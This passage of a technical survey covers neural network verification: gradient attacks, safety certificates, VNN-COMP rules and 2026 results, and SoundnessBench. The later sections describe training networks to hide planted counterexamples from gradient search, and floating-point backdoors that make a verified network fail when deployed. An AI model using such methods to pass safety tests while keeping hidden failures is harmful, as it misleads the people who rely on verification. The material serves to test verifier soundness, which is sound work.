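The exact solver is slow, so starting it while violations remain wastes time. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, found that violations remain at that point because gradient searches stay near their starting points and miss violations elsewhere. Their method samples states from the whole region, labels each as a violation or not, and trains a set of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the method then draws training states from the boxes where violations are likely.

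The table compares PGD with this mapping method, using averages over three runs. The certified share is the percentage of truly safe states that the proof covers.

| Task | State variables | Certified share, PGD | Certified share, mapping | Total time, PGD | Total time, mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
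| Racing car | 4 | no proof | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Mapping was faster than PGD on every task, although PGD's times varied widely between runs. On the robot arm, their standard deviation was larger than their mean. The certified share improved clearly on the robot arm but not on the pole, where boxes fit the curved edge of the unsafe states poorly. Uniform random sampling produced no proof on the robot arm within 5,000 rounds of training, whereas mapping needed about 2,100.

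#### From the certificate to a car

Clement and colleagues used the racing-car certificate as a safety filter. Before the car acts on a steering command from its normal controller, the filter predicts the next state. If that state lies in the certified region, the car follows the command. Otherwise a backup controller, which the proof covers, takes over. The filter keeps the car safe if the car starts in the region and the learned model of its motion under the backup controller is exact.

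In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the normal controller hit an obstacle in all five and the backup controller in four. The filtered car had no collisions, and the filter intervened 58% of the time on average. The backup controller's collisions are surprising, since the proof covers that controller. They may have happened because the verified model treats the width of the free corridor as constant, while real obstacles make it vary. The filtered car also braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified region, so the runs do not show how much of its success came from the certificate. Clement and colleagues then drove a real one-tenth-scale car around a track with six obstacles without a collision.

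### Attacking a learned model of the system

A learned model can also help engineers look for failures in a system that they can run but cannot describe by formulas, such as a large simulation program. PGD needs gradients, and many such programs do not provide them. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, attack a neural network that imitates the system:

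1. Run the simulator from random starting states with random inputs, and record the trajectories.
2. Train a ReLU network to predict the state at a given time from the starting state and the inputs.
3. Use PGD or another falsifier to find a starting state and inputs for which the network predicts an unsafe state.
4. Run the simulator with the same starting state and inputs. If it also reaches an unsafe state, the counterexample is real.
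5. Otherwise, exclude this counterexample and return to step 3.

The test systems include an automatic transmission and a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. Training a network on up to 33.6 million recorded states took between 6 minutes and 4.3 hours. Kundu and colleagues chose each network's size by how often it led to real counterexamples. Because training is slow, they also developed a version that uses decision trees and no gradients.

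Step 4 is necessary because the network makes prediction errors, and a search for extreme predictions can easily find one. Suppose the true system is x′ = 0.7x and x starts between 0 and 1, so the next state is never above 0.7. If states above 0.75 are unsafe and the network wrongly predicts 0.76 from x = 1, PGD returns x = 1 as a counterexample, but simulating it shows that the next state is actually 0.7. Step 5, as described, removes only that one input, so the next search could return an almost identical one.

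The opposite error is harder to catch. If states above 0.68 are unsafe and the network never predicts more than 0.67, the search finds nothing to run in the simulator, although the system is unsafe. Without a limit on the network's error, a proof that the network never predicts an unsafe state would not show that the system is safe. Kundu and colleagues confirm counterexamples in a simulator, so engineers would have to repeat a run on the physical machine to show that it fails in the same way.

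## The yearly verification competition, where tools attack before they prove

The verifier α,β-CROWN produced many of the proofs described so far. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such programs every year since 2020. Its problems include the ACAS Xu networks, certified image classifiers and stability conditions for controllers, so the results also show how much a network's training affects how hard it is to verify.

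### Rules and scoring

A problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related problems form a benchmark. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between machines with a graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processors but no graphics processor. Tools earn points for each problem as follows:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
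| Correct proof | 10 |
| Valid counterexample | 10 |
| Wrong answer | −150 |
| "Unknown", crash or timeout | 0 |

One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. For each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100, and a negative total counts as zero. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Since 2025, tools have received no bonus for speed.

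Nobody knows the right answers to most of the problems in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the violating input, and the organisers run the network on it. If the violation is real, every tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. A tool that claims a false proof loses no points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

### One problem from attack to proof

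A network with two inputs shows how α,β-CROWN's usual stages (PGD, a bound pass, then branch and bound) fit together. Let the margin be

h(x₁, x₂) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

Suppose PGD starts at (0.2, 0.1). Both neurons are active there, so h = 2.5 − 2x₁, and the search increases x₁ until it reaches 1, where the margin is 0.5. This is the true minimum, so a search from any other starting point would find no violation.

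The bound pass comes next. The input to each neuron ranges from −2 to 2, so CROWN's upper lines are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Subtracting both from 2.5 gives h ≥ 0.5 − x₁. This lower bound can be as low as −0.5, so the specification is still unsettled. Branch and bound then starts from the ranges computed for the hidden neurons, as Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial.

Branch and bound can now split on the first neuron:

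- If it is inactive, its output is zero, and h ≥ 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is at least 0.5. This case is proved.
- If it is active, its output is x₁ + x₂, and h ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which can still be as low as −0.5. Splitting on the second neuron makes the network linear in both of the resulting cases, and the smallest margin in each is 0.5.

Three cases are enough here, but a real problem can need millions, so α,β-CROWN also tightens the bound on each case. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent (the "α" in its name) and builds conditions such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 into the bound (the "β"). It can also add cutting planes, extra linear constraints that tighten the bound further. For small networks, it can use a mixed-integer solver.

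The tool keeps attacking during branch and bound because a violation may be easier to find in a smaller region. For example, let h(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − 1.6·ReLU(−x), again for x between −1 and 1. A search that starts to the right of zero ends at x = 1, where the margin is 0.5, and misses the violation at x = −1, where the margin is −0.1. After the tool splits the region at zero, a search of the left half finds the violation from any starting point below zero.

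### Choosing a split from a false counterexample

When a bound pass fails, it also produces a possible counterexample. In the example with two inputs, the bound 0.5 − x₁ reaches −0.5 at the corner (1, −1), among other points. The network's actual margin there is 0.5, so the corner is a false counterexample, which violates the specification only in the relaxed version of the network.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses such points to choose the next split. At (1, −1), the first neuron's input and real output are both 0, but its upper line gives 1. The second neuron's input is 2, where its upper line is exact. The first neuron therefore causes the whole error, so it is the one to split.

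Their method, DRG-BaB, has four steps:

1. Find the corner of the input box where the linear lower bound is smallest.
2. Run the real network there. If the margin is zero or less, the specification is false and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, measure the gap between the upper line and the ReLU at that point, for each unstable neuron whose upper line the bound used.
4. Multiply each gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound, and split on the neuron with the largest product.

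The method ignores gaps below the ReLU because α,β-CROWN can already reduce them by adjusting the lower lines. The upper line depends only on the neuron's range, so splitting is the main way to improve it. A neuron with a narrower range can be the better one to split. Suppose one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. If their inputs at the false counterexample are 8 and 0, the gaps above the ReLU are 1 and 2, so the neuron with the narrower range has the larger error.

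A failed PGD attack is less useful for this purpose because it returns a point where the real network meets the specification, and the relaxed network may not violate it there. Li, Song and Li rejected PGD as a source of guidance for this reason.

DRG-BaB was built into α,β-CROWN and compared with two existing branching rules. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB tries out promising splits before choosing one. Each cell gives the mean number of branches, then the mean time.

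| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699, 9.8 s | 8, 7.1 s | 6, 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533, 25.2 s | 52,884, 30.9 s | 19,768, 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474, 40.7 s | 48,757, 29.4 s | 34,936, 26.1 s |
| Digits | 911, 8.5 s | 996, 9.6 s | 651, 8.4 s |

DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the problems for the wide network, but a few very hard ones made its average worse. FSB needed the fewest branches on every network, and the least time on all but the deep one. The false counterexample may matter less than the paper's title suggests. When Li, Song and Li measured the gaps at the centre of the region instead, the mean number of branches rose only from 8 to 11 on the deep network, but from 52,884 to 79,847 on the wide one.

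Verifiers can also save time by skipping some of the bound computations. As a verifier fixes the states of more neurons, the lower bound usually rises until it passes zero. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, therefore look for the crossing point as if searching a sorted list. If a case needs 12 splits, the verifier can compute bounds after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 splits, then narrow the range between 8 and 16. This takes 8 computations instead of 12. Finding the exact point is useful because a proof after 12 splits also covers all the smaller cases that further splitting would create. On 500 image problems, their method reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

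### Attacking properties that are not about labels

Standard attacks look for a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a different label. Competition problems are more general. Each one lists alternative sets of one or more conditions, and a counterexample must meet every condition in at least one set. DNNF (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) converts these problems into ones that standard attacks can handle.

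Property 3 of ACAS Xu shows how a reduction of this kind can work. The property fails when "clear of conflict" (COC) scores no higher than any of the other four advisories. Extra layers at the end of the network can compute

s = the sum, over the other four advisories, of ReLU(score(COC) − score(other)).

This number is zero exactly when the input is a counterexample. An attack can treat the extended network as a classifier with two labels, "safe" with score s and "violation" with score 0, and search for an input where "safe" no longer scores higher. Standard attacks also use the same radius for every input variable, but here the distance can vary by 300 feet and the bearing by only 0.12 radians. An extra first layer solves this by converting numbers between 0 and 1 into the original units.

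If a property can fail in several ways, each way becomes a separate problem. Local robustness with ten classes produces nine problems, one for each wrong label. Agate, a tool that Shriver entered in 2026, uses a similar transformation but combines all the problems into one network.

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Monotonicity, for example, requires that raising an input never lowers the output. An attack can handle these properties by joining the two inputs into one longer input and running the network on each half. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express them directly. In 2026, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 problems in a monotonicity benchmark for ACAS Xu.

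### Rounding and the 2025 results

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results for seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN came first. It found 1,082 violations and produced 1,493 proofs, with no errors. NeuralSAT came second, with 1,055 violations and 1,382 proofs.

SobolBox took the riskier approach of relying on samples. It spreads points evenly over the input region, refines the ones with extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The tool gave 55 wrong or unsupported answers under one test of counterexamples and 437 under a slightly looser one.

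The organisers used two tests because they had found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. Computers round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and programs add a neuron's inputs in different orders, which can change the sign of a margin very close to zero.

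The strict test accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification when the organisers ran the network themselves. The looser test also accepted inputs that missed a violation by up to a millionth, to allow for rounding. It could therefore count a correct proof as an error, such as a proof that a network's margin is always positive when its smallest margin is half a millionth. Under the looser test, CORA's errors rose from 2 to 20, NNV's from none to 19 and NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17, while α,β-CROWN still had none. SobolBox had 382 additional errors, but the totals don't distinguish false claims from true claims about tiny margins.

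For 2026 the organisers chose a compromise. They run each counterexample in a fixed version of the same software, on an ordinary processor, and apply these rules:

| Input | Output in the organisers' run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly inside the region | Violates the specification exactly | 10 points, and tools that claimed a proof lose 150 |
| Exactly inside the region | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 points, with no effect on other tools |
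| Any other case | | Not a valid counterexample |

Two tools can now earn full points for opposite answers. The tolerance is also a hundred times larger than in 2025, so a tool can earn points for nearly refuting a true property, but a near refutation can no longer make a correct proof count as an error. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* acknowledges that the reference run also rounds its numbers. The rule makes verdicts reproducible but can't guarantee that they are mathematically right. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to submit proofs that a separate program can check.

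### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total.

| Tool | Score | Violations | Proofs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
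| CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score, or shared it, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its one error was on SoundnessBench, whose networks hide counterexamples from gradient search. Verification has become much faster since Reluplex, which needed days for some of the ACAS Xu problems. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds each.

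The penalties affected the ranking. NeuralSAT made all 94 of its errors on two benchmarks and scored zero on both. If it had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and taken third place from PyRAT. Agate's result was mostly due to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so it is weak evidence about the transformation described above.

The competition's scoring relies on other tools to expose false proofs, and the results on small vision transformers show the weakness of this approach. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a strong PGD attack succeeded. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT therefore scored 100 and α,β-CROWN 61.5. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition had no means of checking them. On a different benchmark, with eight known violations, ACT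 found one and lost points for errors on the other seven.

#### A verifier written with an AI system

vibecheck, the runner-up, is the work of Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University. They created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines established techniques, including bound propagation, adjustable lower lines and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new".

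Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. The competition recorded no errors for vibecheck, meaning that no other tool found a valid counterexample to any of its 1,947 proofs. That is encouraging for a program of this kind, since a single mistake in a bound can make a proof false, but the competition doesn't check the proofs directly.

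### What an attack and a bound solve alone

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then CROWN with adjustable lower lines, and returns "unknown" if none of these settles the problem. It never splits a problem into smaller ones, and it ran without a graphics processor. It had results on 16 of the regular benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives SuperSimple's count, then α,β-CROWN's.

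| Benchmark | Violations | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 29, 29 | 120, 121 |
| ACAS Xu | 38, 47 | 54, 139 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 662, 662 | 161, 418 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 33, 33 | 0, 127 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 35, 38 | 0, 139 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 6, 6 | 0, 6 |
| All 16 benchmarks | 1,007, 1,087 | 544, 1,607 |

SuperSimple found 93% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 34% as many proofs. α,β-CROWN found 80 more violations, 45 of them on SoundnessBench, and 1,063 more proofs. Most of the violations were in the sentence classifiers, and without those classifiers the figures are 81% and 32%. On most of these benchmarks, a simple attack finds nearly all the known violations, and the more elaborate methods are needed mainly for proofs.

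The zeros for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet exaggerate the difference, because the designers left out the problems that plain CROWN could prove. The malware benchmark is now too easy to separate good verifiers from basic ones, since SuperSimple settled 149 of its 150 problems.

SuperSimple did much better on ACAS Xu than the PGD search by Boetius and colleagues, which generally found no counterexamples. Gradient search can therefore work in these large regions, although the two experiments used different settings and covered different properties.

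SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors on a benchmark that turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. The tool answered 65 of the 100 problems correctly, but the penalties reduced its points from 650 to −1,450.

### How training changes the verifier's work

The CORA benchmark tests the effect of training by keeping the architecture fixed. Every network has seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons, and one was trained for each combination of three image datasets and three methods, which were ordinary, interval and set-based training. Set-based training propagates zonotopes, which are sets with parallel opposite faces that can track some of the dependencies between neurons that intervals lose. The time limits average only 30 seconds because the benchmark's designers wanted to reward networks and tools that make verification fast.

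The best tools found 127 violations and 25 proofs in the 180 problems and left 28 unsettled. SuperSimple settled 147, only five fewer than the best tools, so splitting could gain little with such short limits. The published tables combine the three training methods, so they do not show which one helped most.

A 2026 benchmark tests networks that resist attacks much better. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with an interval loss, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified images to give the highest share that could be robust.

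| Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | At most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255, standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
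| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255, wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

The standard network at 2/255 has higher clean and certified accuracy than any certified network compared earlier at that radius. The wide network classifies more clean images correctly, but the verifier proved fewer robust. The wide network may still be the more robust of the two, since the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images. At 8/255 the verifier left very few images undecided, as in CTBench. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks took more than 830 hours of computing.

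For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these problems across a range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. The time limits averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN settled 38 problems, proving 27 and finding violations in 11, and vibecheck settled 33. SuperSimple also found 11 violations but proved nothing, so the complete verifiers' additional results on these networks were all proofs.

#### Unstable neurons

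Training affects verification time largely through the number of unstable neurons, which was far lower after SABR training than after PGD training. The ReluSplitter benchmark separates this effect from the others by working in reverse. It takes an existing problem and rewrites the network so that it computes exactly the same function with more unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always active. The network could compute the same output in two steps:

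ReLU(2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)).

The inner expression always equals z, so the function has not changed, but both inner neurons are unstable. CROWN's bound on the original neuron is exactly z, while the best lower line with the same slope for the rewritten version is z − 0.5. The rewriting makes the proof harder without changing the network's accuracy or robustness.

The benchmark contains original and rewritten problems from ACAS Xu and several image classifiers, and allows three times as long for the rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved all 96 true properties, whereas PyRAT proved 70 and SuperSimple 28. All four tools found all 24 violations. An attack only needs to evaluate the network and its gradient, so rewriting the same function affects an attack much less than a proof.

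The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, some of which allow changes to only a few pixels. Another benchmark uses a quadrotor controller and a Lyapunov function, trained with CT-BaB, that together have only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 80 of its problems, proving 68 and finding violations in the other 12. NNV and PyRAT found nine and eight of the violations, but no other tool proved any property.

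## Networks built to hide counterexamples from gradient search

A false proof can go unnoticed when no tool finds a counterexample. At the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark for which ACT reported 200 proofs in 2026. No other participant found a violation, but Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they had removed the images for which PGD succeeded.

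In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to violate their specifications at chosen points while keeping gradient search from finding those points. Any verifier that reports a proof for such a specification has a bug. Huan Zhang, a co-author of the paper, co-leads the team behind α,β-CROWN, one of the verifiers in which the benchmark exposed a bug.

### Why an attack can miss a violation

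A failed attack shows only that the points it visited satisfy the specification. How much this says about the rest of the region depends on the shape of the margin. Consider a network with one input between −1 and 1:

h(x) = 0.999 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The margin is zero or less only within 0.001 of either end, which is a thousandth of the region. PGD still finds a violation from any starting point except zero, because the margin slopes down towards both ends.

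Now compare a network whose violations lie in a narrow notch:

h(x) = 0.5 − 510 · [ReLU(x − 0.899) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.9) + ReLU(x − 0.901)].

The bracket is zero except between 0.899 and 0.901, and it peaks at 0.001 when x = 0.9. The margin is therefore 0.5 outside this narrow notch and drops to −0.01 at the bottom of it. Outside the notch the gradient is zero, so PGD stays where it starts. A random starting point has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing in the notch, and even from there a step of 0.01 would jump out. With 25 inputs and a notch equally narrow in every direction, the chance of landing in it would be 10⁻⁷⁵.

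A bound is sound however narrow the notch is. If a piece of the region contains 0.9, any correct lower bound on that piece is at most −0.01, so a sound verifier never discards it. The verifier may find the violation or run out of time, but it cannot report a proof.

### Planting a wrong answer

For each network, Zhou and colleagues generated 20 random inputs with random labels from two classes. Each input had 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1, and ε was 0.2 or 0.5. They planted counterexamples for ten of the inputs and left the other ten alone, so that developers could not assume every specification was false. The method has four parts:

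1. For each of the ten inputs, pick a point near a random corner of the region, where every coordinate differs from the original by at least 98% of ε.
2. Train the network to give the wrong answer at that point, with a loss that becomes zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01.
3. Run PGD in all 20 regions and train the network to answer correctly at the points it finds.
4. Keep the points that PGD found in the last 300 epochs and train on all of them, not just the newest.

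Keeping the wrong class's lead small in step 2 makes the planted violation harder for attacks to find, whereas the usual classifier loss would keep raising that class's score. In tests on four versions of a small convolutional network, an average of 0 to 1.2 out of ten counterexamples stayed hidden with the usual loss, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the loss that caps the lead.

The window of past points matters even more. Correcting the network at one point often breaks it at points it had got right, because the planted wrong answer pulls in the opposite direction. When Zhou and colleagues trained on only the newest point, or the newest ten, no counterexamples stayed hidden. With a window of 100, the average number that stayed hidden ranged from 3.6 to 8.

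After training, the networks still gave the wrong answer at all 260 planted points. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every region with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. They kept the 206 counterexamples in regions where both attacks failed. The benchmark has 26 models with nine architectures, including vision transformers, though one model had no counterexamples left.

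In two of the models, the nearest correctly classified point found for each counterexample was very close, at an average distance of 0.00026 in a convolutional network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 in a vision transformer with ε = 0.2. The paper attributes the attacks' failure to this closeness to the decision boundary. But closeness alone isn't enough, since PGD easily finds the violations in the sloped network above, even though they lie within 0.001 of the boundary. Training against so many attacks probably also removed the slopes that would have led PGD to the planted points.

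### The bugs it exposed

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits neurons and one that splits inputs. They also tested two versions of Marabou. The table compares the number of false proofs with the number of hidden counterexamples in the affected networks. Tanh is a smooth alternative to the ReLU.

| Verifier | Affected networks | False proofs |
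|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 7 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformers | 19 of 20 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could handle the vision transformers.

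The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and outputs the average inside it at each position. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the bounds were for the wrong layer, and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to the external solver Gurobi.

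The shared library also weakens the competition's method of checking tools against one another, because agreement between two verifiers is less evidence for a proof when the same code computed both bounds. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA.

False proofs can also make a verifier look unusually good. On the vision transformer inputs without planted counterexamples, Marabou reported proofs for 100%, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none. Without the planted cases, this would have looked like a major advance.

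SoundnessBench is much less sensitive to small errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and every intermediate bound by a fixed fraction. On four convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only at fractions between 26% and 50%, although shrinking the region by 3% is enough to exclude every planted point. The tools' bounds in the regions with planted points were probably too loose to give a proof in 100 seconds, even with a substantial error that made proofs easier. In the same networks, both tools could prove robustness for 35% of the ordinary inputs when splitting inputs. A verifier could therefore pass the benchmark with bounds that are wrong by several per cent.

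The 2026 competition used two new networks built on the same idea. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 problems and vibecheck for 39, while SuperSimple's PGD found none. α,β-CROWN took 20 to 113 seconds per counterexample, although it usually needs little more than a second on Tiny ImageNet. This suggests that its opening attack failed and a later stage succeeded. A tool called n2v found 14 counterexamples, probably with its own PGD search, so one implementation of PGD may find points that another misses.

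The SAT ReLU benchmark is built from 100 3-SAT formulas, half with a solution and half without. The organisers know which are which, so they can check a tool's answer in either case. They are considering using such known answers to score tools in future competitions.

### How much attacks miss on ordinary networks

Gradient search has failed on networks that nobody designed as tests. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine adversarial-example defences from papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients, which make a gradient attack fail without removing the counterexamples. Attacks adapted to these defences defeated six completely and one partly.

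Rounding each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification can hide counterexamples from gradient search. Tiny changes to the image then usually have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. But rounding barely changes the image, so an attacker can ignore it when computing gradients and include it again when checking the result.

Some networks have this problem even when no defence has been added. The competition includes traffic sign classifiers whose neurons output only −1 or 1, which also makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere. α,β-CROWN found violations for 36 of the 45 problems, vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No other tool settled any of the 45.

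Measuring how much PGD misses requires complete verification, which can determine whether a counterexample exists. In 2017, Vincent Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact error under attack of a digit classifier trained by Wong and Kolter. At ε = 0.1 it was 4.38%, slightly more than PGD had found and well below Wong and Kolter's upper bound of 5.8%.

The 2026 competition allows a broader comparison, using the eight benchmarks that contained violations, had results for SuperSimple, and were fully settled by the best tools. SuperSimple's PGD attack found all 730 violations on six of them, but missed 9 of 47 on ACAS Xu and 16 of 50 on SAT ReLU. These figures assume that the best tools' proofs are correct. They also describe one simple attack, so they don't show how many violations a stronger one would miss.

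The gap was also small for the certified image classifiers in CTBench. But it can be very large when the attack uses a poor loss, as happened with the digit classifiers trained with Gödel logic.

The planted counterexamples are a poor guide to how often attacks fail in practice. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with layers of up to 1,000 neurons on just 20 inputs for 5,000 epochs, which gave the networks ample capacity to memorise isolated wrong answers. SoundnessBench shows that training can create the isolated bad points that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out, but it doesn't show that ordinary training does. The result matters more if a developer has a reason to deceive, because they could use the same method to make a network pass an attack-based safety test while keeping a chosen failure.

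### Verified networks that fail when they run

Proofs can also fail in practice because of rounding. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims about a network they had not built for the purpose. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. A year later, Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploited rounding errors in a complete verifier's solver.

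A verifier that avoids these errors can still prove a statement about the wrong object. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish the theoretical network, which uses real numbers, from the deployed network, which rounds after each operation. Suppose a neuron computes

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

The exact answer is 1, which is also the result in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216, so the answer is 0. The neuron's output therefore depends on which precision the machine is using, and an attacker can connect the neuron to the rest of the network so that its output changes the prediction.

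Szász and colleagues added such a detector to a digit classifier trained by Wong and Kolter. The altered network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. A different detector responded to the order in which the machine added numbers. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network with this detector was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten together.

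All ten configurations tested, which covered eight verifiers including forerunners of α,β-CROWN, missed both the precision detector and the hardest of the three order detectors. Missing that order detector may matter less in practice, since it did not change the predictions in any of the eight environments tried.

An attacker has to plant these backdoors. In an ordinary network, rounding changes the margin only slightly, so rounding usually matters only when the smallest margin is close to zero. The competition runs every counterexample in one fixed environment because of such borderline cases. Measuring accuracy on the machine that will run the network, with the same precision and batch size, would also easily reveal the backdoors in these experiments. An attack run on the deployed program itself has an advantage over a proof here, because any violation it finds is real on that machine.

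### Sound rounding and checkable proofs

A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The resulting interval will contain the exact real-number answer, but it may not contain the deployed network's answer if the machine adds the numbers in a different order.

Suppose a verifier computes 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only the number 1. If the deployed program adds 1 to 16,777,216 before subtracting, it gets 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, it would have rounded the first sum outwards to the range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. The final interval would run from 0 to 2 and contain the program's answer.

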